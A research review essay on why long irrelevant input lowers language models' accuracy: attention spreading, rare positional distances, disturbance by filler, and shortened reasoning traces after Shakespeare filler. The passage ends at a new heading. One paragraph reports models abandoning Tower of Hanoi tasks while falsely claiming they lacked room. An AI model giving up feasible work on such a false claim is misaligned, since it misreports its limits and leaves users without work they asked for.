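Liu's paper is a single-author preprint from early November 2026, whereas Du and colleagues published in the *Findings* volume of EMNLP 2025, a reviewed conference on language processing. This difference matters less than it might because the reviewed paper reports single runs and contains errors in its figures, while Liu has released the measurements for every trial so that others can check them.

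The range of the experiments is a more serious limit. The largest of the five models has 3 billion parameters, less than half as many as Llama or Mistral, and only one went up to 32,000 tokens. Most of the evidence comes from looking up a value, which requires no reasoning. On MMLU, the only task the two studies share, there is no visible neutral text beyond 4,096 tokens, so the losses of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens lack the control that made the lookup result convincing. The experiments also leave out mathematics and programming, where Llama's masked losses most exceeded its losses with spaces.

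Neither Du's group nor anyone else seems to have replied. In May 2026, six months before Liu's preprint, some of the same researchers published *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* (Du, Harris and colleagues, 2026), which gives a theoretical argument that length alone makes rotary attention increasingly unreliable, whatever the input contains. This should happen whether the filler is visible or masked. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which uses rotary encoding, answered at least 96% of its lookups correctly across 32,000 tokens of visible text, so any such effect at that length is too weak to spoil a simple lookup.

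## Ways that extra length could change a model's computation

Du and colleagues found that accuracy fell even when they masked the filler, and also when they put spaces before adjacent evidence and question text. Three mechanisms could explain at least some of these losses. The filler may take attention away from the evidence. The distance between the evidence and the question may be one that rarely occurred in training. Or irrelevant text, even a little of it, may disturb the vectors the model uses to compute its answer. Each mechanism would cause a loss in some arrangements and not in others, so the experiments can partly distinguish between them.

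### Attention spread over more tokens

Suppose again that the evidence is a single token, scoring $g$ above each of $N$ filler tokens. ($N$ now counts only the filler.) Its share of attention is then

$$A_E = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-g}}$$

With a gap of $g = 8$, the evidence gets about 3,000 times as much attention as any one filler token. Its share of attention is about 0.75 with 1,000 filler tokens and about 0.09 with 30,000. To hold the share constant, the gap must grow with the logarithm of $N$, which means adding about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in filler. A share of 0.75 requires a gap of 8.0 with 1,000 filler tokens and 11.4 with 30,000.

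In real models, the gap between evidence and filler scores varies widely between attention heads. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* reports the spread between the highest and lowest scores in each head of two Gemma models as they read about 4,000 tokens of code. The averages were 5.69 and 5.82. Evidence can't outscore filler by more than the spread, so a gap of 8 is more than an average head could produce. With 30,000 filler tokens, an average head would give the evidence at most about 1% of its attention. The widest spread in the smaller model was 14.78, which would let the evidence keep up to about 99%, so a model that does its lookups with its sharpest heads might lose almost nothing.

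The share of attention that the evidence keeps also depends on its length. If 100 evidence tokens each scored 8 higher than 30,000 filler tokens, they would together keep a share of 0.91. Looking up one variable in a list probably depends on only a few tokens, so it should suffer more from the spreading of attention than a task that draws on a whole paragraph.

Nor does a small share necessarily produce a wrong answer. The head's output is

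$$o = A_E\, v_E + (1 - A_E)\, v_F$$

where $v_E$ is the evidence's value vector and $v_F$ is the weighted average of the filler's. If $v_F$ is close to zero, the evidence's signal is faint but nothing competes with it. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a small transformer of this kind to decide whether a string of zeros and ones starts with a one. It was right on every string they tried, up to 1,000 symbols, though its confidence sank towards 50% as the strings grew. In a second version, the other symbols also contributed to the output. That version could go wrong once the gap was no larger than the logarithm of the number of other symbols. Whether spreading does harm therefore depends on what the filler contributes, and 30,000 spaces may contribute something much easier to ignore than 30,000 tokens of essays.

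Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers on the same task. Those trained on strings of 10 symbols barely beat guessing on strings of 1,000, which suggests that training makes the gap only as large as the training lengths require. To correct this, they multiplied every score by $\ln n$, where $n$ is the input length. A gap of $g$ becomes $g \ln n$, and since $N$ is nearly equal to $n$, the share becomes roughly $1/(1 + n^{1-g})$, which doesn't shrink with length as long as $g$ is at least 1. With this change, the models classified the long strings perfectly, whatever length they had trained on.

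The same change raised a translation model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale of 0 to 100, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the test sentences were longer than the training sentences. It made no significant difference when the lengths were similar. This limits what the theory can explain about Llama, whose context window is more than four times as long as the 30,000-token inputs. If Llama trained on enough texts as long as those inputs, it could have learned gaps large enough for them.

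The logarithmic rule assumes that every filler token scores exactly $g$ below the evidence. When scores vary, a longer input is more likely to include a token that matches the query almost as well as the evidence does. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the keys as random points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. In this model, the multiplier on the scores must grow as $n^{2/(d-1)}$ to keep attention on a handful of the closest tokens. In five dimensions, going from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens would require a multiplier 5.5 times as large, compared with 1.5 times under the logarithmic rule. Bruno and colleagues note that other assumptions lead to the square root of the logarithm, and they attribute the disagreement to the geometry of the competing scores. The simple derivation probably suits a run of identical spaces better than essays, where scores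 vary more.

Some models already adjust for length. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derived the logarithmic rule in a simplified model and presented it as a justification for the scaling in the Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending context windows. *TabICLv2 (2026)*, which describes a model for data tables, distinguishes several versions of the idea. YaRN applies a fixed rule. Scalable-Softmax multiplies the scores by $s \ln n$, with a separate learned $s$ for each head. Another method computes the multiplier from the query and ignores the length.

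Tests on trained models give these corrections moderate support:

- According to *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention (2025)*, models trained with the correction from the start cope better with lengths beyond their training, while adding it to a finished model brings "some degree of improvement".
- In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism (2025)*, Scalable-Softmax improved the retrieval of a hidden passkey from long inputs with almost every position encoding tested, including rotary encoding.
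- *Softmax is not Enough* describes a correction that sharpens attention when it looks too diffuse. A small model trained to find the largest of up to 16 items was right 53.8% of the time with 1,024 items, and the correction raised that to 57.7%.

The last gain is small compared with the loss, since the model scored 98.6% with 16 items. The added items were also candidates for the largest item, not neutral filler. The same correction also improved a Gemma model on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks, but only after fine-tuning with the correction in place, and the problems themselves grew in those tasks. None of these tests added neutral filler to a fixed reasoning problem, so they don't establish that spreading caused the losses Du and colleagues measured.

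### Distances that are rare in training

Distance affects attention through the rotary encoding that Llama and Qwen use. The encoding treats each query and key as a set of arrows in a plane, one for each pair of numbers, and turns each arrow at its own rate as the position number rises. Before the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

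$$q_m \cdot k_n = \sum_i |q_i|\,|k_i| \cos\big(\varphi_i + (m - n)\,\theta_i\big)$$

where $|q_i|$ and $|k_i|$ are the lengths of the $i$-th pair of arrows, $\varphi_i$ is the angle between them before turning, and $\theta_i$ is the turn per position in radians.

Suppose one pair turns by 0.0001 radians per token. Over 30,000 tokens it turns by 3 radians, almost half a circle, which can change the cosine from positive to negative. If nearly all the distances in training were below 1,000 tokens, that pair would rarely have turned by more than a tenth of a radian, so the model would have had little training on the scores that a half-turn produces.

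An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that long distances between tokens are rare in training data. A text of $L$ tokens contains $L - i$ pairs of tokens at distance $i$, so a text of 2,048 tokens has 2,047 pairs of neighbours and only one pair at the greatest distance. Short texts contain no pairs at long distances. When they cut SlimPajama, a large training collection, into texts of at most 2,048 tokens, less than 5% of the pairs were 1,536 or more tokens apart.

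An and colleagues tested whether the rarity of a distance in training matters by training two models with 1.3 billion parameters on this collection, one with a window of about 2,000 tokens and the other with 4,000. During training, they recorded the longest input from which each model could retrieve at least two of four hidden six-digit numbers. The model with the longer window reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But when each model first reached 1,280 tokens, that distance had appeared in its training about 100 billion times. How often a distance had appeared therefore predicted success better than the window or the total amount of training did. This is still a correlation across two training runs, because the researchers couldn't vary the frequency of a distance by itself.

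Their remedy, STRING, provides more direct evidence. It replaces the largest distances between tokens with smaller ones that the model is well trained on. In an input of nine tokens, the last token is normally at distances 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the tokens before it and itself. STRING drops the three largest and reuses the others, giving 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0, and then adds a small constant to the reused distances so that the nearest tokens remain distinct. Without further training, this raised the average score of seven models on the four-number test by 18 points. It also raised the scores of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B by more than 10 points on two broader benchmarks for long inputs. STRING leaves the tokens and their number unchanged, so the gain can't come from spreading attention over fewer tokens.

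The same study makes it harder to apply this explanation to Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Du and colleagues used. The model's retrieval of the hidden numbers deteriorated markedly only at distances above 90,000 tokens, but its accuracy on exam questions fell by 11 points with a gap of only 3,750 tokens. If rare distances caused both problems, reasoning must be far more sensitive to them than retrieval is. That is possible, but An and colleagues tested their two small models only on retrieval.

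*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* later restated the explanation in terms of training updates. Suppose a distance occurs with probability $p$, the loss responds to a score with strength at most $B$, and the score responds to the model's weights with strength at most $G$. Then that distance contributes at most $pBG$ to the average update, so rare distances have little influence on training. The model may still handle them well, because rotary attention uses the same weights at every distance and what the model learns from nearby tokens may carry over. Liu's lookup results suggest that it sometimes does, since using neutral text to put the evidence 32,000 tokens away from the question did almost no harm.

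Running STRING on the inputs with visible spaces would help show whether distance causes the drop in accuracy. If accuracy on the exam questions recovered with all 30,000 spaces still in place, distance would be the likely cause. The masked inputs wouldn't be suitable for this test, because closing the gap completely would turn them back into the short input.

### Predictions disturbed by irrelevant text

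Kukreja and colleagues put 1, 12, 50, 100 or 300 tokens of unrelated text in front of short questions and measured the logit of the correct answer. It stopped falling at about 50 tokens, whereas the first two mechanisms predict more harm as filler accumulates.

If attention were simply spreading over more tokens, the logit should have kept falling between 50 and 300 tokens. In the formula above, the ratio of attention on the evidence to attention on the filler is $e^g/N$, so that increase in length cuts the ratio to a sixth, whatever the value of $g$.

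Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the effect to about ten attention heads in each model. Without added text, these heads attend to the question and to the marker at the start of the input. When irrelevant text is added, they shift some of that attention to it and copy some of its content to the position where the model predicts the answer. The copied content has almost no direct effect on the correct answer's logit, which falls because the question's words contribute less. The loss of attention in these heads soon reaches a limit.

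Much of the harm is also indirect. One experiment replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the model, at the final position, with the head's output when the model was given only the question. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the five models. Stopping the same heads from attending to the irrelevant text from that position raised the logit by at most 0.17. The irrelevant text has probably already altered the vectors that these heads work with by the middle layers, so blocking access to it there comes too late.

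Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. A short unrelated statement raised its correct-answer logit by 0.5. A paragraph of about 100 tokens lowered the logit by a similar amount, but replacing the heads' outputs had no clear effect.

Lowering the correct answer's logit changes the model's answer only if another token's logit ends up higher, which may be why neutral prose in front of a mathematics problem barely lowered accuracy for most models in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The effect is complete at 50 tokens, so it should appear in full at the shortest length tested and can't explain losses that build up over thousands of tokens, such as Llama's on variable sums with spaces in front. However, Kukreja and colleagues didn't test beyond 300 tokens, so a different disturbance might begin later.

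Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, studied much longer inputs. They took reasoning traces for 60 competition mathematics problems and had a larger model mark five to seven key conclusions, or insights, in each. They then inserted newlines and spaces at sentence boundaries between an insight and the answer, increasing the distance between the two by up to 40%. For an insight near the start of a typical 16,700-token trace, a 40% increase is about 6,700 tokens of filler.

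Lei and colleagues measured attention scores before the softmax, because extra tokens would shrink each token's share of attention even if distance had no effect. At 40% added distance, the average score from the answer to the insights fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B-it. The decline was steady and too consistent to be due to chance.

Those percentages are hard to interpret, though. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged, so only the gap between the insight's score and the other tokens' scores matters. If the other scores fell by the same amount, the insight's attention weight would not change. The averages also cover all the heads in a layer, including many that may play no part in finding insights.

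The measurement also doesn't isolate distance completely. The insight's vectors can't change, because the filler comes after it. But the answer token can attend to the filler in earlier layers, which may alter its query and thereby lower the score. Masking the filler would remove this possibility. Lei and colleagues conclude from the decline in Gemma that the pattern isn't specific to one position encoding. But Gemma applies rotary encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions and showed a much smaller decline, which would also be consistent with the rotation causing most of the decline. The two models differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

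Another of their experiments more closely resembles Du and colleagues' inputs with filler in front. Given only the insights, Qwen3-8B assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.387. Adding about 16,700 random tokens before the insights lowered the probability to 0.127, although the insights were still close to the answer. Repeating the question beside the insights hardly helped, so the distance to the original question can't be the main reason for the drop. When the model's real reasoning replaced the random tokens, at the same length, the probability was 0.545. The real reasoning contains useful information, so it isn't a neutral control, but the comparison shows that nearly 17,000 tokens of preceding text isn't necessarily harmful in itself. Random tokens are highly unusual input, and they may disturb the model's vectors as well as take attention.

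### Mechanisms against conditions

The table shows the results expected if each mechanism acted alone. The first four conditions come from Du and colleagues, the fifth from FLenQA and the last from Liu's lookup task.

| Condition | Attention spread over filler | Rare distance from evidence to question | Disturbance by irrelevant text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | Loss grows with length | Loss grows with distance | Loss appears early, then levels off | Fell |
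| Spaces between evidence and question | Loss, unless heads score spaces very low | Same loss as with essays | Possible loss, if spaces disturb the model | Fell, but less than with essays |
| Spaces before adjacent evidence and question | Loss | No loss | Possible loss, if spaces disturb the model | Fell |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | No loss | Loss | No loss | Fell |
| Evidence repeated, with no other filler | Little or no loss | No loss, since a copy is always near | No loss | Fell in at least some models |
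| Neutral text between evidence and question, simple lookup | Loss | Loss | Small loss | Hardly changed |

Masked filler receives no attention, so it can't have lowered accuracy in that condition by spreading attention more thinly or by disturbing the vectors of the visible tokens. That leaves distance, the third mechanism, or some other fault caused by the masked stretch itself.

When the spaces come before the evidence, the distance between the evidence and the question is the same as in the short input, so distance can't explain the performance loss. Spreading and disturbance both remain possible explanations. Here, disturbance can also change the evidence's own vectors, because the evidence tokens can attend to the filler before them. Evidence at the start of the input keeps exactly the vectors it had in the short version.

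None of the three mechanisms explains both losses, so the losses may well have different causes. If so, the two experiments support each other less than they seem to. Each could reveal a separate weakness, though Du and colleagues treat both as demonstrations of one effect of length. An ordinary long input might trigger either weakness, both or neither. The lookup row shows that all of these effects can be too weak to matter on an easy task.

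A single cause not listed in the table is still possible. Both arrangements put the question about 30,000 positions from the start of the input, and some heads direct much of their attention to the marker that opens it. If the distance changes that marker's score, it also changes how much attention is left for the evidence. An experimenter could check this by placing filler directly after the marker, masking that filler, and putting the evidence and the question side by side after it. This input would differ from the short one only in the distance to the marker.

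## Shorter reasoning after long irrelevant input

Extra input could also lower a reasoning model's accuracy by shortening the trace it writes before answering. Even if the model missed no evidence, it could reach an answer in the usual way and then stop before finding its mistake. Rodionov and colleagues found that irrelevant text shortens traces, often by a third to a half, and that accuracy on hard problems usually falls as well. It is harder to establish that the shortening causes the fall.

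### Olympiad problems after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare

Rodionov and colleagues tested five reasoning models: Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Kimi K2 Thinking. The main test problems came from IMOAnswerBench, which has olympiad mathematics problems with short answers, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 PhD-level science questions. In the long version, the prompt opens with 64,000 tokens from Shakespeare's plays under the heading "Old data". A line marks the end of the old data, and the instruction and the complete problem follow.

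The problem is therefore right next to the trace, much as the evidence was next to the question when Du and colleagues put their spaces first. Rodionov and colleagues chose Shakespeare because a model should easily recognise the plays as irrelevant and spend no effort on them. Every model could write up to 80,000 tokens of reasoning in every condition. The few traces that reached this limit were excluded from the comparison, so it can't explain why traces got shorter.

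The table gives the results on the olympiad problems for three of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, Shakespeare first | Change in points | Trace, no filler | Trace, Shakespeare first | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −5.7 | 9,240 tokens | 6,252 tokens | −32% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −6.7 | 28,771 tokens | 16,415 tokens | −43% |
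| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −9.8 | 24,180 tokens | 11,876 tokens | −51% |

Among these three models, accuracy fell more in those whose traces shrank more. But three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the most accurate of the five without filler (82.8%), lost little.

Shortening also reduces accuracy much less on problems that a model finds easier. On the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120b wrote 33% less after Shakespeare, about the same reduction as Gemma's on the olympiad problems, but its accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%. Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24% less and fell from 87% to 85%. If a model's first answer is usually right, further checking mostly confirms it, so skipping the check loses little accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues suggest that on easy problems the shortening may even cut out wasted effort. However, the comparison is imperfect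 because programming differs from mathematics in more than difficulty, and input limits of about 30,000 tokens left room for less than half as much Shakespeare.

### What the shorter traces leave out

A reasoning trace can be shorter because the model reasons more concisely or because it stops sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) warn that a shorter trace may show only that the model stopped sooner, so they compare runs of the same question at matched reasoning lengths. Rodionov and colleagues instead recorded where in each trace the model first wrote down a candidate answer. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that are easier than the olympiad ones.

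| Model | First candidate answer, no filler | First candidate answer, Shakespeare first | Whole trace, no filler | Whole trace, Shakespeare first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | token 797 | token 698 | 3,421 tokens | 2,375 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-27B | token 574 | token 516 | 4,689 tokens | 2,545 tokens |
| Gemma 4 31B | token 656 | token 638 | 1,929 tokens | 1,227 tokens |

With filler in the input, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning traces were on average 2,144 tokens shorter, and only 58 of those tokens were lost before the first candidate answer. In all three models, at least 90% of the shortening came after that answer. The models used nearly as many tokens to reach a first answer as they did without filler.

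In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, Rodionov and colleagues divided 500 traces per condition into steps and classified each step. After long input, traces were more likely to end once the model had stated its final answer, and they contained less double-checking and less expressed doubt, leaving fewer places where the model might catch an error.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five models generated 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching the answer they eventually gave. That share doesn't measure the value of late reasoning, because it leaves out the traces in which a late check replaced a wrong answer.

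*VERS* (2026), which describes a method for steering a model's reasoning, measured the value of late checking by comparing continuations of the same text. Once a model's answer had settled, typically after about 540 tokens, the experimenters either let it continue or made it close the trace and write an answer. Closing the trace lowered accuracy by 3.9 points (95% interval 0.5 to 7.3), and by 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. Late checking therefore improves accuracy by an amount of the same order as the losses after Shakespeare, though the models and questions differ.

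But the same experiment shows that a model can write much less without losing accuracy. With steering, the reasoning after the model settled on an answer fell from 2,388 tokens to 588, while accuracy stayed at about 53%. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared longer and shorter traces that followed the same plan and found that, for models trained to reason, the longer ones were no more accurate on MATH-500. Where a longer trace did do better, its extra text contained more checking. If the Shakespeare text lowers accuracy by shortening the trace, it probably does so by removing useful checks, and the number of missing tokens is a poor measure of how many checks were lost.

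### The same trace after different inputs

When whole traces are compared, the model has written a different one in each condition, so it might stop early after Shakespeare because that particular solution looked more finished. Rodionov and colleagues ruled this out by taking nearly complete traces, cutting off the end and having the model write it again. The trace up to the cut was identical each time, and only the text before the problem changed.

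The model finished 21% of the traces with no filler, 26% after 128 tokens of Shakespeare, and 46% after 16,000 tokens. In one example, the problem was to count the positive whole numbers that divide 196, and the trace had already reached 9 by two methods. The model began another check with no filler or 128 tokens, but with 16,000 tokens it wrote that the result "checks out" and gave the answer.

The same test gave less uniform results on two other models. The table shows how often each model finished the traces, broken down by the input before the original trace and the input before the rewritten end. The chat condition puts unrelated tasks and their answers before the problem, as earlier turns of a conversation.

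| Model and origin of the trace | Finished, no filler | Finished, Shakespeare | Finished, chat | Finished, chat with four exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, written without filler | 12.2% | 14.8% | 18.8% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, written after Shakespeare | 3.1% | 11.0% | 11.3% | 14.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B, written without filler | 35.0% | 35.5% | 56.8% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, written after Shakespeare | 16.1% | 16.1% | 32.9% | 34.2% |

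Shakespeare text made Qwen3.5-27B somewhat more likely to stop reasoning but barely changed how likely Gemma was to stop. Even so, Gemma's complete traces on MATH-500 were 36% shorter after the Shakespeare text. Either the text affects Gemma before the point where the test traces were cut, or the test misses part of the effect. An earlier chat made Gemma much more likely to stop.

Rodionov and colleagues then measured the model's confidence. They removed the last 64 tokens from traces by Qwen3-32B and inserted a sentence in which the model rates its partial solution on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". For traces originally written without filler, the model chose the top rating 62.0% of the time when no filler preceded the problem, 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare and 90.4% with 16,000. For traces originally written after Shakespeare, the share rose from 41.2% to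 85.4%. The partial solutions were the same at every filler length, so better reasoning can't explain the higher ratings.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the rating scale. The model nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, so the experiment measures a shift from "Highly likely" to "Almost certain". When Rodionov and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the share of top scores rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%. The direction was the same on both scales and when they cut the traces in half. A model that rates its work more highly would plausibly check it less, but the ratings don't prove that confidence determines when it stops.

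A model may also stop early because it predicts that it will run out of tokens. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) call this context anxiety in *Lost in Context*. They gave models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, and found that models sometimes abandoned it, claiming that a solution would exceed their limits, although they had enough tokens. Such claims accounted for 73.4% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 10.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

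A similar misjudgement about how much room is left fits the traces badly, though it would be understandable after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Models that make this misjudgement give up on a solution, whereas in the example about 196 the model stops because it accepts the solution it has. Igbinedion and colleagues also found that models expressing this worry used 54% more tokens when they did succeed. A shortage of room also shouldn't make a model rate its partial solution more highly.

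### A second check with the filler kept or removed

In the most direct test of whether filler harms reasoning, Rodionov and colleagues had two models recheck their work on the olympiad problems that followed Shakespeare text. They added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of each reasoning trace and let the model continue, with the Shakespeare text either kept in front of the problem or removed. Each cell gives accuracy and the average length of the whole trace.

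| Model | Shakespeare, no recheck | Recheck, Shakespeare kept | Recheck, Shakespeare removed | No filler at any point, no recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0%, 6,252 tokens | 68.3%, 8,058 tokens | 71.8%, 10,301 tokens | 72.7%, 9,240 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8%, 16,415 tokens | 68.5%, 18,191 tokens | 69.3%, 19,865 tokens | 74.5%, 28,771 tokens |

For Gemma, rechecking recovered 1.3 of the 5.7 lost points with the plays still in the input and 4.8 without them. The recheck was also more than twice as long without the plays, at roughly 4,000 tokens compared with 1,800.

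This is strong evidence that the text before the problem affected how well Gemma checked, as well as whether it checked at all. The two versions differ only in that text. Both start from the same trace and contain the same instruction to check, so differences in the original solution or in the difficulty of the problems can't explain why Gemma did better in one.

The result for Qwen3.5-27B is much weaker. Removing the plays raised its accuracy by 0.8 points, or about three of the 400 problems in IMOAnswerBench, which could easily be chance. Its accuracy was still 5.2 points lower than without filler. Some of that loss may come from reasoning it wrote before the plays were removed, since a model that rechecks a finished solution tends to follow its earlier reasoning. Its traces were also still about 9,000 tokens shorter than those written without filler.

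The last column isn't quite a fair target for either model, because those traces, written without filler, had no forced recheck. If the recheck sentence improves them too, the remaining gap is larger than the table shows.

### Length, content and format

Removing 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare shortens the input, but it also removes the plays' content and the label "Old data", so the recheck test can't show which of the three impaired the checking. Separating them would require rechecking the same traces with different fillers of the same length and with the same filler at different lengths. Rodionov and colleagues made some of these comparisons in other parts of the study, and the results don't all support the same explanation.

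Changing the text at a similar length made almost no difference. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with olympiad lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5% with traces of 11,055 tokens, against 64.0% and 11,876 with Shakespeare. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% with 15,465 tokens, against 67.8% and 16,415. The lemmas were from the same field as the problems but were not selected to help solve them. So neither the subject nor the style of the plays seems to shorten the traces. In the test with regenerated endings, the share of traces that finished rose from 26% to 46% as the same irrelevant text was extended from 128 to 16,000 tokens. Both results are what one would expect if length itself were responsible.

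On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-27B's traces shrank from 22,837 tokens to 17,429 after Shakespeare's plays and to 6,222 after an unrelated chat. Its accuracy fell to 85% after the plays and 81% after the chat. The chat also made Gemma much more likely to finish its trace, while the plays had left the trace unaffected. A few exchanges probably contain far fewer tokens than the plays, so the form of the added text must matter a good deal. Perhaps the short answers in the chat serve as examples of how long an answer should be.

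Rodionov and colleagues also asked models to solve two independent olympiad problems in one response. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had lost little accuracy when the problem followed Shakespeare text, fell from 82.8% to 68.3% on the first problem and 65.8% on the second, even though one extra problem is much shorter than 64,000 tokens. However, this condition also changes the task, because the model has to solve two problems instead of one.

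The plays aren't perfectly neutral either. Several Qwen3-32B traces included speculation about whether a mathematics problem came from *Coriolanus*, and one trace for a geometry problem retold part of the plot before returning to the square and the rectangle. Qwen3.5-27B's traces typically began by identifying the old data as irrelevant. These experiments used neither blank nor masked filler, so they don't provide a comparison like the one between spaces and masked tokens in Du and colleagues' study.

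Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the shortening. The closest independent measurement is in *Lost in the Noise*, which found a weak negative correlation between distractor length and output length. Rodionov and colleagues would predict that direction, but a correlation across different items is a much weaker test than comparing the same problem with and without filler. In the same experiments, distractors that resembled the question made models reason for longer while accuracy fell. Irrelevant input can evidently lengthen a trace as well as shorten it, and a longer trace does not protect accuracy if the model uses it to examine the distractor.

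The same study also compared random documents with random chats on GPQA, and which kind of text lowered scores more apparently depended on the model. The score of gpt-oss-120b fell from 78.2% on the plain questions to 75.3% with documents and 65.9% with chats, so chats again did more harm to this model. Documents did more harm to two Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, for example, fell from 71.0% to 51.6% with documents and 64.3% with chats.

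In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before each GPQA question and ran gpt-oss-120b at its lowest reasoning effort. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points. A model that reasons very little makes few checks that could be dropped, so the small loss is consistent with the idea that irrelevant input lowers accuracy by shortening the reasoning trace. But the filler was much shorter than 64,000 tokens, which could also explain the small loss, and the study didn't examine whether the traces got shorter.

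### Attempts to restore the missing reasoning

If shorter traces cause the loss in accuracy, restoring their length should reverse it. Rodionov and colleagues first prompted the models to use the maximum possible effort and write out every intermediate step and rejected hypothesis. They report that this lengthened traces by 10% to 15%, but their table shows such an increase for Gemma and gpt-oss-120b and none for Qwen3.5-27B.

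| Model | Prompt | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, Shakespeare first | Trace, no filler | Trace, Shakespeare first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | standard | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | maximum effort | 74.4% | 70.5% | 28,755 | 15,960 |
| Gemma 4 31B | standard | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Gemma 4 31B | maximum effort | 73.8% | 70.9% | 10,624 | 7,198 |
| gpt-oss-120b | standard | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
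| gpt-oss-120b | maximum effort | 73.9% | 61.8% | 27,525 | 13,494 |

The prompt did not prevent the shortening. Adding Shakespeare text still shortened Gemma's traces by 32%, gpt-oss-120b's by 51%, and Qwen's by slightly more than it had without the prompt. Similarly, the instruction to reason step by step in FLenQA raised accuracy for most of the 2024 models but did not stop it from declining as the input grew longer.

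Accuracy didn't rise and fall with trace length, however. After Shakespeare, the stronger prompt made Qwen's traces slightly shorter and raised its accuracy by 2.7 points, while gpt-oss-120b's traces became longer and its accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Differences of this size may be partly due to chance, but they don't support the idea that each additional token of reasoning recovers some accuracy.

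Fine-tuning was far more successful at restoring the traces. Rodionov and colleagues suspected that the shortening arises early in the training that teaches a model to reason, perhaps because so many of the training problems appear on their own. They fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, an open model at that stage, on a tenth of its original reasoning data. They left some examples unchanged and began others with up to 16,000 tokens of filler, which was a passage of Shakespeare, one unrelated exchange or several exchanges. The table compares the original and fine-tuned models on MATH-500, with filler of up to twice that length.

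| Input | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 94.5%, 2,671 tokens | 96.1%, 2,869 tokens |
| Chat, 16,000 tokens | 92.2%, 1,781 tokens | 94.5%, 2,674 tokens |
| Chat, 32,000 tokens | 89.1%, 1,611 tokens | 89.8%, 2,606 tokens |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 91.4%, 1,908 tokens | 93.8%, 2,806 tokens |

With 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare, the original model wrote 29% less than without filler, while the fine-tuned model wrote only 2% less. This shows that the shortening isn't an unavoidable result of processing more tokens, since training can largely prevent it. But the model was fine-tuned on Shakespeare and chats, and Rodionov and colleagues tested it on the same two kinds of filler, so it might still stop early after source code or web pages.

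Accuracy recovered much less. The fine-tuned model still lost 2.3 points with Shakespeare, down from 3.1 before fine-tuning, and 6.3 points with the longer chat, up from 5.4. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the shorter trace can't have been the whole cause, because the model wrote nearly as much as it did without filler and still solved fewer problems. Rodionov and colleagues conclude that the habit of checking is easier to restore than its effectiveness, which is consistent with Gemma's weaker rechecks when the plays stayed in the input.

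But the evidence for that conclusion is weak. All eight scores are consistent with a sample of 128 problems, and four of them could not come from a single run over all 500. In a sample that size, the remaining loss with Shakespeare is three problems, and the loss with the longer chat grew from seven problems to eight. Olmo already solved nearly all of these problems before the irrelevant input was added, so a recovery would be hard to detect. The olympiad set, where the other models lost 6 to 10 points, would be a better test of the fine-tuned model, provided that a 7-billion-parameter model can solve enough of it.

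## Stable averages and changed individual answers

The argument that longer inputs harm reasoning depends on accuracy falling as the input grows, and most experiments report accuracy as an average over many questions. That average can stay level while individual answers change. If filler makes a model fail ten questions it got right without it and solve ten it got wrong, its score stays the same. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang looked for such changes by asking recent models each question many times, with and without filler. Average accuracy usually changed little, but accuracy on a minority of questions changed a lot.

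### Ten thousand tokens of made-up words

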